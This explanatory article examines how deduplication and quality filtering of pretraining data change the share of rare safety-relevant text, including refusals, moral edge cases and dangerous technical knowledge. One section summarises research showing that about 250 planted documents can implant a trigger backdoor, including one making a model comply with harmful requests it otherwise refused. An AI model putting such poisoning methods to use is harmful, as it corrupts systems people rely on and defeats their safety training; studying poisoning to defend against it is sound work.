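# How pruning and deduplicating pretraining data change rare safety-relevant behaviors in language models

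## How a pretraining corpus is cut down, and which rare content matters for safety

Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each token (roughly a short word or part of one) from the ones before it, over trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, but it does not consistently answer questions or decline them. It learns to answer questions and refuse some requests mostly in post-training, when developers train it on example conversations and reward it for good answers.

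Much of the pretraining text comes from the web, and developers delete most of what they collect before training starts. Data pruning means deleting training examples by a score of their usefulness. Deduplication means deleting repeated text so that one copy, or a few, remain. A filter is a rule or classifier that deletes text by its content or quality. (Weight pruning is a different thing despite the name: it deletes parts of the network, usually to make the model cheaper to run.)

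Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it afterwards, though the same may not be true of tendencies such as refusing. Much of what a model knows about medicine, violence or right and wrong therefore depends on which pages were kept.

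### From web crawl to training corpus

Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, is a convenient example because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes every step used to cut down its pretraining data. Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages from commercial providers and Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

First, a text extraction program strips out the menus, adverts and page code and keeps the readable text. The choice of program matters. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), two purpose-built extractors raised a benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. Reflection wrote its own extractor because the open ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, which means extraction can lose content before anyone has judged it.

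Reflection then computed a short fingerprint of each text and kept one document per fingerprint, which left 97 billion documents. It attached about forty signals to each, including length, the fraction of repeated phrases, the number of blocked words, and whether the site's address appears on a public blocklist. Classifiers sorted the documents into mathematics, code, STEM (other science and engineering), English and non-English. Many open pipelines delete the non-English part. About 40% of documents pass the English test of FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, according to *FineWeb2* (2025).

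Within each group, Reflection removed near-duplicates, which are documents that share most of their word sequences. It then applied heuristic rules, which set fixed thresholds on surface features such as document length or average word length. Finally, it applied a quality classifier, a small model that predicts which pages a larger model would rate as worth reading. The table gives the surviving text in trillions of tokens and excludes the non-English group, which Reflection processed separately.

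| Group | After sorting | After near-duplicate removal | After heuristic rules | After quality classifier | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 (no classifier) | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| STEM | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |
| All four | 111.0 | 52.7 | 19.5 | 9.7 | 9% |

A token of mathematics was about five times as likely to survive as a token of general English. That gap is partly deliberate. Reflection tested the standard heuristic rules, at their usual thresholds, on the technical web text in its final mixture and found that they would have removed 80–88% of it, so the company wrote separate rules for each of five groups of text. None of the five groups was for advice threads or arguments about ethics. Reflection did inspect the documents that each leading candidate rule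 would remove, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no separate figures for advice threads or arguments about ethics.

The safety filter in Beam's pipeline was modest. Reflection removed not-safe-for-work content and scrubbed sensitive personal information, but left detectors for individual harms to future work. Other developers put the safety check elsewhere. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a dedicated classifier for sensitive content among its early rules, before deduplication. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a safety score into the quality filter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most pretraining as relying on simple rules, such as lists of web addresses and profanities, that remove only a small amount of harmful text.

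The final step, setting the mixture, reintroduces repetition after deduplication, this time favoring pages that a classifier scored highly. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion of them were unique, so Reflection repeated some sources. On average, the English web text appeared 1.5 times, the STEM text 2.1 times and the code 2.3 times. Within the English web text, the best-scoring pages appeared about twice. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, goes further. One of its example schedules discards the bottom 40% of pages by quality score and repeats the top 5% seven times. The paper also notes that the number of copies a page has on the web is a weak sign of quality, which deduplication discards.

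Only a few percent of the raw web data survives these steps. The Olmo 3 team cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion (3.8%) before choosing the final mixture, and Li and colleagues cut 184.9 billion to 6.4 billion (3.5%). In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that one heavily filtered open corpus kept 2.1% of tokens. An optional last filter can remove most of what remains. FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

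The order of steps varies too. Beam's near-duplicate removal came before the heuristic rules, whereas the Olmo 3 team ran the rules first. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) applies some rules before deduplication and more after it. The order probably matters for rare text. If the rules run first, a text with forty slightly different copies has forty chances to pass them, while a text with a single copy has one chance under either order.

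### Redundancy, low usefulness and harm

Developers delete a text because it is redundant, not useful enough, or harmful. Redundancy depends on the rest of the corpus, so even an excellent page may be deleted if a better-ranked copy exists. Usefulness depends on what the developers want the model to do well, which in practice means a set of benchmarks. Harm depends on the reader and the setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this dependence on context among the difficulties of filtering, along with the many languages of the web and cultural bias in moderation.

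In practice, one filtering step can remove documents for different reasons. Li and colleagues scored each document for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and deleted it if any score fell below the threshold. This step removes both well-written pages that score badly on safety and harmless pages that are garbled, and both removals count as quality filtering.

A web page can also be both useful and harmful, which gives reasons to keep it and to remove it. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) sorted web documents by subject and quality and found that those on sensitive subjects were mostly high quality and mostly news articles, probably about such things as war and protest. A quality filter should keep those articles, while a filter based on subject will tend to remove them.

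Quality filters also don't reliably recognise good writing on unpleasant subjects. Reflection assembled a small set of web pages to expose the weaknesses of quality classifiers, and included well-written pages on taboo subjects. Two popular public classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52 on this set, where 1 means that every good page ranks above every bad one and 0.5 is chance. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. The set tested several weaknesses at once, so we can't tell from these scores how much the taboo pages contributed to the errors.

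### Moral edge cases, refusals and dangerous knowledge

Some kinds of text make up a tiny part of the web but matter a good deal for how safely a model behaves. The examples below are invented, but they resemble real forum posts.

A moral edge case is a text about a situation in which ordinary moral rules conflict, or in which one detail changes the verdict. For example, a home carer might post on a forum about a woman with dementia who asks every evening when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. The carer has been answering "soon" and wants to know whether she should stop. Most people tell her to carry on. Then someone asks what the carer says on the mornings when the woman is lucid, and half the people in the thread change their minds.

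Deduplication will probably keep this thread because it would score as unique. A classifier for educational prose will likely rank it low because it has typos, quoted replies and half-sentences. It contains no words that a blocklist would catch, but a similar thread about abuse or sex easily could.

A refusal is a response that declines a request, or a passage of training text that shows someone declining one. For example, a stranger on a locksmiths' forum might ask how to get into his former partner's flat while she is at work. A regular refuses to help and says that anyone with a right to be inside can ring the letting agent. Assistants learn to refuse mostly in post-training, but base models first learn about refusal from exchanges like this one.

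Refusals come in two forms that a scorer would treat quite differently. Stock phrases ("we cannot give legal advice") appear at the bottom of thousands of pages, and deduplication cuts them heavily. Other refusals, like the locksmith's answer, are unique and short. Their length puts them at risk because a common rule deletes documents of 50 words or fewer (Li and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 25). The bigger risk is that the refusal is in the same document as the harmful request, so a filter that deletes the document because of the request also deletes the refusal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier work for the general point that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents also removes good text.

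Dangerous knowledge is precise technical information that could help someone cause serious harm. A virology paper with a detailed methods section is the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses virology papers. Public research on the subject uses harmless proxies for dangerous material, so its results apply directly only to those proxies.

Most scorers would rate the virology paper very highly because it is fluent, edited and educational. It also contains no profanity and does not come from an adult site. If it exists in several versions, such as a preprint and a journal copy, deduplication would leave one. Older rule-based filters might remove it if it is dense with symbols. Otherwise, only a filter built to detect virology content is likely to flag it, and Beam's pipeline did not have one.

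### A different factor for rare content

Take some kind of content that makes up a share *s* of the corpus. A deletion step keeps a fraction *k* of that content and a fraction *K* of the corpus as a whole. The new share is then

s′ = s × k / K

If developers train for a fixed number of tokens and repeat the remaining data to reach it, the ratio k/K also gives the change in how often that content appears in training. The deletion amplifies the content if the ratio is above 1, even though some of the content was removed, and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. For several deletion steps in a row, the overall ratio is the product of the individual ratios.

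In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured this ratio for broad categories. They labelled a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format, then used two public quality filters to select the best-scoring tokens, about 30 billion. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores text for educational value. The DCLM filter gives higher scores to text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.

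| Category | Change in share, FineWeb-Edu filter | Change in share, DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 3.8× | 2.0× |
| Academic writing | 3.6× | 1.8× |
| Question-and-answer forums | 1.5× | 3.2× |
| Crime and law | 0.7× | 1.1× |
| Creative writing | 0.7× | 2.9× |
| Comment sections | 0.5× | 1.5× |
| Social life | 0.3× | 0.9× |
| Adult | 0.0× | 1.2× |

Under the FineWeb-Edu filter, a token about science was roughly fourteen times as likely to survive as a token about social life. Both filters increase the share of academic writing, where most dangerous knowledge would be. Comment sections, where moral edge cases are likely to appear, gain share under one filter and lose it under the other. Li and colleagues found similar unevenness in their own pipeline, where the model-based filter cut adult content, online communities, games and reference pages most heavily and barely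 cut religion. These categories are coarse, and the carers' thread is a tiny part of any of them that might be more or less likely to survive than the rest, so we can only infer from the table how the filters affect moral edge cases or dangerous knowledge.

Developers would not normally notice such a change, because they tune deletion steps on averages. Reflection judged changes to Beam's data mainly by prediction error on general validation text, and treated a gain or loss of less than 5% in computing efficiency as noise. Suppose refusals make up one token in a million, and a new filter doubles the model's error on them. The average error then rises by only about one part in a million. A deletion step can therefore pass every test its developers set while removing a much larger or smaller fraction of rare content than of everything else. For each kind of deletion, the question is how large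 this difference is and whether it is enough to change what the model knows or does.

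## How often a model must see something to learn it

The ratio k/K shows how a deletion step changes the share of a rare kind of content, but not whether the model ends up learning more or less of it. That depends on how often the model sees the content. Researchers measure this either by the content's share of the training text or by its exposure count, the total number of times the model sees it during training. A deletion step can change one measure without changing the other, so it matters which one determines learning. In experiments, the answer varies with the kind of content.

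### The arithmetic of rare content

Suppose developers draw n documents at random from a corpus in which some kind of document has share p. Each draw misses that kind with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the whole sample misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When a kind of document makes up a small fraction p of the data, the chance that a sample of n documents misses it is very close to e^(−np), so only np, the expected number of encounters, matters. If the kind makes up one document in a million, a sample of a million documents misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of three million misses it 5% of the time.

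A deletion step multiplies the share by k/K, so the expected exposure count over n draws becomes

E = n × p × k / K

A hypothetical corpus of a million documents contains a hundred unique essays and a hundred copies of another text. Deduplication cuts the corpus to half a million documents, but training still draws a million documents from it.

| | Hundred unique essays | One text with a hundred copies |
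|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Exposures before | 1 per essay | 100 |
| Keep rate (corpus average 50%) | 100% | 1% |
| Share after | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Exposures after | 2 per essay | 2 |

Both started with the same share. Deduplication doubled the share of the essays and divided that of the copied text by fifty.

The model sees each essay a second time because the developers repeat the smaller corpus. If they had stopped after one pass, the essays' share of the training data would still have doubled, but the model would have trained on each essay only once, as before. Beam's developers did repeat their data, so its surviving rare pages increased in both share and number of exposures.

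These counts are exact if training goes through the corpus in complete passes. If it draws documents independently, they are averages, and the actual counts vary by chance. The model would then miss any given essay 37% of the time before deduplication and 14% of the time after it. The copied text was almost certain to appear before deduplication, but afterward it also has a 14% chance of never appearing.

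Chance also affects which facts survive when a filter judges each document separately. If a fact appears in m documents and each survives independently with probability k, the fact disappears with probability (1 − k)ᵐ. At the 7% keep rate of Beam's general English text, a fact on ten pages would disappear about 48% of the time, and a fact on a hundred pages about 0.07% of the time. The real risk is probably higher, because pages on the same subject resemble each other and tend to get similar scores.

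### Why a single example can matter

In theory, a model can benefit from seeing an example even once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) tried to explain why image classifiers fit almost every example in their training data, including the mislabelled ones, and still do well on new images. The standard view was that a learner should ignore odd examples and look for general patterns.

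Feldman treats a class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, include one species in foliage and another against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. Feldman assumes that a learner can't label a subpopulation reliably until it has seen at least one example of it.

In a training set of n photographs, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Nothing else in the data determines the label of that one example, so the learner can only get it right by memorizing it. The benefit depends on how common the subpopulation is outside the training set. If it accounts for about 1/n of all photographs, memorizing the example improves the learner's answers on the whole subpopulation and lowers its overall error by roughly 1/n. If it is far rarer, the benefit is close to zero.

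The learner can't tell which case it is in, because it has one example either way. To get the benefit of the useful singletons, it has to memorize the useless ones as well. Feldman proves that

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set.

He calculates this for 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on). About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each singleton that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. With ten classes, a learner that fits none of the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%. That 15% comes from subpopulations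 with no examples in the training set. A subpopulation with frequency p is missed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Wrong labels don't change the conclusion much. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, memorizing it is still the best choice. But when a mislabelled example has many neighbours, their labels show that its label is wrong, and memorizing it can do harm.

Rarity is a poor guide to a document's value when pruning data. The carers' thread about dementia and a page of garbled text may each be the only document of its kind in a corpus, and a score that measures only how unusual a document is will treat them alike. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that much later research makes this mistake, so methods meant to suppress noise also discard rare but valid examples. Feldman's result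 implies that separating the two requires evidence beyond how often something appears, such as a person reading the thread and seeing that it makes sense.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three standard image datasets. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the training images, and compared the models trained with and without each image. The models had memorized an image if training on it made them much more accurate on that image, and the memorization was useful if training on it also made them much more accurate on a test image.

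In ImageNet, the largest collection, about 32% of the training images had a substantial memorization score. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The memorized images were a mixture of unusual examples and plain errors, as the theory predicts. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorized training image clearly helped with one test image. These pairs included 1,462 different test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image.

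The clearest result for pruning came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in such pairs and retrained, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%. A large drop was expected on those test images because they had been chosen for their sensitivity. But they accounted for nearly all of the overall loss, so average accuracy concealed a severe drop in the tail.

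Part of the effect is an artifact of CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. The strongest pairs were almost always of these kinds. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar-looking but unrelated pictures. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory and proposes that memorized rare examples can also help when a task requires combining them.

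### What one exposure does to a language model

An image classifier typically sees its training set many times and has to learn one label per image, whereas a language model may see a web page only once among trillions of tokens. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how a single exposure to a text affects a model.

The researchers repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They formed 7,814 pairs of closely matched documents, then chose one from each pair at random to insert into the training data and held back the other. They compared the resulting model with the original, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

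One exposure made each token of a previously unseen document about 2% more probable, relative to a paired document held out of training. For scientific papers that appeared up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. Documents inserted early in the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of it. After the full official post-training recipe, 89% of the remaining average effect was still present.

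In the same run, scientific papers held out of training also became about 4% more probable per token, which Banaei and colleagues attribute to the related papers they had inserted. This gain was larger than the extra gain from training on the paper itself. For content such as moral edge cases, the number of similar texts in the corpus may therefore matter more than whether any one of them is kept.

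A model that assigns a text 2% more probability is still far from being able to state a fact from it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested recall directly by inserting 2,048 invented facts into ordinary web text, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared in many different wordings, and the models then answered multiple-choice questions about it. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the exposure count, so going from 20 exposures to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 500. Deleting 80% of the exposures therefore lowers accuracy by about the same amount whatever the starting count.

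Exposure to a fact in one language did little to help a model learn it in another. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% of one in the same language. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it was worth 5.9%. Someone estimating a model's exposure to a fact in English can therefore mostly ignore the Arabic pages.

### Facts that compete for space

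In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that models learned almost nothing from data that made up less than a certain share of the training mix, and a great deal once it was just above that share.

The researchers invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and used sentence templates to write short biographies of them. The wording and order changed every time a biography appeared. They mixed the biographies with FineWeb-Edu and trained models of various sizes from scratch. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only an exact completion as correct.

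Biographies made up 10% to 45% of the mixtures, but each person appeared rarely because the biographies covered 320,000 people. A biography is about 100 tokens long, so at 10% the model saw any one person's biography once every 320 million tokens. The table converts the shares for a model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens.

| Biographies as share of training text | One biography as share of training text | Exposures per biography | Details recalled |
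|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 token in 3.2 million | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1 in 1.6 million | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 1 in 1.3 million | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 1 in 1.1 million | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 1 in 0.9 million | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 1 in 0.8 million | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 1 in 0.7 million | 450 | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score 0.4%, so at 20% the model had learned nothing usable. It began to learn when each biography made up about one in every million tokens.

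In the table, the biographies' share of the training data rises together with the number of times the model sees each one, so the two effects can't be separated. Gu and colleagues therefore kept the share at 20% and trained sixteen times longer, until the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Recall stayed near zero, although at a 40% share about 400 exposures had been enough for 40% recall. The training needed to reach a given level of recall grew at least exponentially as the share fell, so longer training is a poor substitute for a higher share.

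Model size had a similar threshold effect. With the share fixed, recall stayed near zero up to a critical size and then climbed quickly above 60%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies at a 40% share, recalled about 80% of the details after only about 100 exposures to each person.

#### The knapsack explanation

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by competition for storage in the model. Earlier work that they cite estimates that a model stores roughly two bits per parameter, or about 140 million bits for the small model. The details of one invented person take about 46 bits, so all 320,000 people would fill about a tenth of that storage. The model had room for them, but training reduces the average error over the whole mixture, so storage goes to whatever reduces that error most.

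The choice resembles packing a knapsack with the items that are worth most for their weight. A bit spent on biographies lowers the average error in proportion to how often the model meets that person. A bit spent on web text follows a law of diminishing returns, because the most useful patterns of language come first. If web error falls with model size M as M^(−α), the value of one more bit is proportional to M^(−α−1). The biographies are worth storing only when their frequency exceeds that value, so the threshold frequency is

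f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

A larger model has already stored the more valuable web patterns, so rarer facts become worth keeping. The jump occurred because all the biographies in the main experiment were equally frequent and so crossed the threshold together.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more frequent than others and looked for the frequency at which recall dropped below 80% in models of different sizes. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, while the theory had predicted an exponent of 1.283. Doubling a model's size cut the threshold by slightly more than half. They found a similar relationship in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views to approximate how often a fact appears on the web, though the slope differed between families.

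The threshold of one token in a million therefore applies to a very small model. Most of the experiments used one training run per setting, and the largest models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on only one or two billion tokens. The evidence that a threshold exists and falls with model size is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value in a frontier model.

Forgetting might also produce a threshold. A model that sees a fact too rarely may forget most of what it learned from one exposure before the next. Gu and colleagues note that Chang and colleagues proposed this in 2024 after inserting new facts into a training run. Banaei and colleagues saw the effect of early exposures fade, and *LMEnt* (2025), which tracks mentions of people and places through a pretraining corpus, reports that models keep learning and forgetting facts as training proceeds. Under either explanation,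 how frequently a model sees a fact matters more than the total number of exposures.

#### Sharp thresholds and smooth averages

Real text is less uniform than invented biographies, and its facts differ in frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues expect each fact to have its own threshold, which would make the jump less sharp when results are averaged across facts.

That fits the evidence from full-size models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Accuracy followed a smooth S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation. The publication count is only a rough guide to what was in the training data, but the pattern holds in models far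 larger than any in the controlled experiments.

Because of the threshold, the effect of deleting data depends on how often a fact appeared beforehand. Halving a fact's frequency may change nothing if the fact is common, but can keep the model from learning it if it was just above the threshold. Deleting other data can also lift a fact over the threshold by increasing its share of what remains. Gu and colleagues use this effect in one of their proposed remedies, which deletes some biographies at random so that the rest appear more often.

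Later training may not make up for examples lost from the pretraining data. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when models continued pretraining on documents with updated facts, an entity's frequency in the original pretraining data was the strongest predictor of whether a model ever learned the update. For several rare entities, no model learned the update.

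### When the count matters and the share does not

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data, suggests the opposite. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examined backdoors. These are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiments, the behavior was harmless, with the model producing gibberish after the trigger.

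The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

This result conflicts with that of Gu and colleagues less than it seems to when both are expressed as numbers of exposures. Souly and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, at 20 tokens per parameter. Under the threshold law of Gu and colleagues, the share of the text that the material must make up for a model to learn it falls as the 1.152 power of the model's size. The required number of exposures is this share multiplied by the amount of text, so it falls only as the 0.152 power, or by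 about a third from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Both accounts therefore predict a nearly constant count across this series of models.

Experiments that held model size fixed give better evidence against the share of planted documents as the deciding factor. Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the same number of planted documents had a similar effect. They also trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, varying the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. In the biography experiments, by contrast, halving the share from 40% to 20% eliminated recall, and even seven times as many exposures did not restore it.

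The same held for a behavior closer to safety, complying with harmful requests that the model otherwise refused. When this behavior was planted during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many planted examples the model needed to learn it.

Souly and colleagues studied a few narrow behaviors and say that more complex ones might need more examples. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so even for this narrow behavior, the total number of examples isn't the only factor.

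#### Why a trigger may be easier to learn than a fact

The difference is most likely due to storage. All 250 planted documents teach the same rule, so the model sees it 250 times. The rule takes few bits to store and improves the prediction of every token that follows the trigger. In the knapsack picture, it is a small item of high value. The biographies contain 320,000 separate sets of details, and storing one person's employer does not help the model predict the next person's.

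Interference may matter too. A distinctive trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so ordinary training is unlikely to overwrite what the model learned about it. The invented people's names were drawn from the same 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, which makes the people easy to confuse. Neither team studied both kinds of content in the same model, so these explanations remain untested.

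Distinctiveness would also explain why broad effects depend on a text's share of the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction of the training text and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted fraction. Here the corrupted and clean text affect the same general predictions, so the outcome depends on their proportions.

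### Which pattern fits safety-relevant content

Dangerous knowledge most resembles the biographies. A detailed laboratory protocol consists of many specific facts, each of which takes up space in the model and helps little with anything else. A deletion step could make such facts too rare for a small model to learn but leave them common enough for a large one. Tests on small models would then overstate how much knowledge the step removes from large ones.

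Stock refusals seem more like a backdoor trigger, because the model learns a simple, general rule from their many copies. If learning depends on the number of examples, deduplication could remove most of these phrases and still leave enough for the model to learn the rule. This is an inference from backdoors, which are much more distinctive than polite refusals, so it may not apply here.

It is harder to say how often a model must see moral edge cases, because it would need to learn how to weigh competing considerations rather than a fact or a phrase. But Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for simple procedures, such as calculating the slope of a line between two points. Their model solved problems it had never seen, so it had learned the method from examples that were all different.

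In the deduplication example, the model ended up seeing the copied text and each essay twice. That is far below the hundred or so exposures that even the better-performing biography model received, so a small model probably couldn't recite any of these texts. But the model now encounters whatever the hundred essays have in common 200 times, up from 100. If a method of moral reasoning builds up across different texts, as the slope calculation did, deduplication has strengthened it even if the model can't recite any of the essays.

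## Removing exact and near-identical copies

In the example of the hundred essays and the copied text, developers find every copy and keep exactly one. In practice, methods differ in what counts as a copy, which copy they keep and how many copies remain. Each of these choices can raise or lower the share of rare content in the data.

### Three ways to find copies

The simplest method is exact hashing, the fingerprinting step in Beam's pipeline. A hash function gives identical documents the same short number, so developers can delete any document whose number has already come up. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, reports that this step cut 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion. The K2 team stored the numbers in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally registers a new number as already seen. They set this error rate at one in a thousand, so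 some unique documents were also deleted, but too few to matter for any kind of content.

Exact hashing misses any copy with even one changed character. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) give an example of two sentences in a news corpus that differ only in punctuation. They developed two tools for such cases, one for repeated passages and one for similar documents.

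The first tool removes repeated substrings. It joins all the documents into one long string and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the string, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The entries "ana" and "anana" are neighbors because both start with "ana". Repeated text always ends up in neighboring entries like these, so a single pass down the list finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues deleted repeats of at least 50 tokens and left the rest of each document in place. In C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed some duplicates, 7.2% of tokens still belonged to such repeats, including one 61-word sentence about wedding designs that appeared 61,036 times.

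Cutting repeated passages out of documents can separate the remaining text from its context. Lee and colleagues warn that the repeated part may be an attribution, in which case the model learns the content without its source. Safety notices probably face the same risk. If a hundred laboratory procedures open with the same long warning, deduplication could remove the warning and keep the procedures.

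#### MinHash

The second tool, MinHash, compares whole documents and is the standard method for finding near-duplicates. It treats a document as the set of its overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too much computation, so MinHash estimates their similarity instead. It hashes every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest hash. Across two documents, each distinct sequence is equally likely to produce the smallest hash, and the two documents' smallest hashes match if that sequence appears in both. The chance of a match is therefore *s*, the fraction of the distinct sequences across both documents that they share. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of numbers,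 called its signature.

Locality-sensitive hashing then divides the signature into *b* buckets of *r* numbers each. Two documents count as duplicates if they agree on every number in at least one bucket, so a computer only has to look for documents with identical buckets. The chance of a match follows in a few steps:

- All *r* numbers in a given bucket agree with probability s^r.
- The bucket fails to match with probability 1 − s^r.
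- All *b* buckets fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- At least one bucket matches with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

*The FineWeb Datasets* uses 14 buckets of 8 numbers and counts two texts as a match if any bucket matches. For two texts with 75% similarity, each bucket matches with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. All 14 fail to match with probability 0.90¹⁴, or about 0.23, so the texts match about 77% of the time. Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20, which takes far more computing but gives a sharper similarity cutoff.

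| Similarity | Match probability, 14 buckets of 8 | Match probability, 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 60% | 21% | 2% |
| 70% | 56% | 30% |
| 75% | 77% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 85% | 98.8% | nearly 100% |

Lee and colleagues ran a second check on each match and treated two documents as duplicates only if few edits would turn one into the other. FineWeb has no such check, so about one in five pairs of documents with 60% similarity count as duplicates under its setting.

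#### When one word changes the verdict

MinHash ignores which words differ. Suppose an ethics course has two versions of a 200-word case in which a patient refuses a blood transfusion, and the patient is forty in one and fourteen in the other. The changed word affects five of the 196 five-word sequences in each version, so the versions share 191 of 201 distinct sequences and have a similarity of 95%. FineWeb's setting would almost certainly delete one version, which would remove the contrast that shows age matters.

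Near-duplicate removal is weak on moral edge cases because many of them depend on a single detail, and two versions that differ only in that detail can be mistaken for copies. It is unclear how much text this affects. If each version came with its own 300-word discussion, the similarity would drop to about 24% and both would almost certainly be kept. The risk is mainly to cases presented without discussion, such as exam questions and survey vignettes.

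Chains of matches can also remove texts that are not very similar. FineWeb puts documents A and B in the same cluster if both match C, even if they do not match each other, and then keeps one document from the cluster. According to *K2-V2*, small clusters are often successive versions of one page, such as a staff list that changes over the years. An advice page revised every year could form such a chain, and the one version kept might give quite different advice from the first.

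### Which copy survives

FineWeb keeps a random document from each cluster of duplicates. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes an English web corpus, prioritizes the most recent crawl. The K2 team preferred curated sources, such as Wikipedia or paper archives, to the general web, and newer copies to older ones.

When copies are exact, the choice of which one to keep matters only if a later step uses the text's source. For example, if the kept copy comes from a blocklisted site, the text disappears from the corpus even though allowed sites also had copies.

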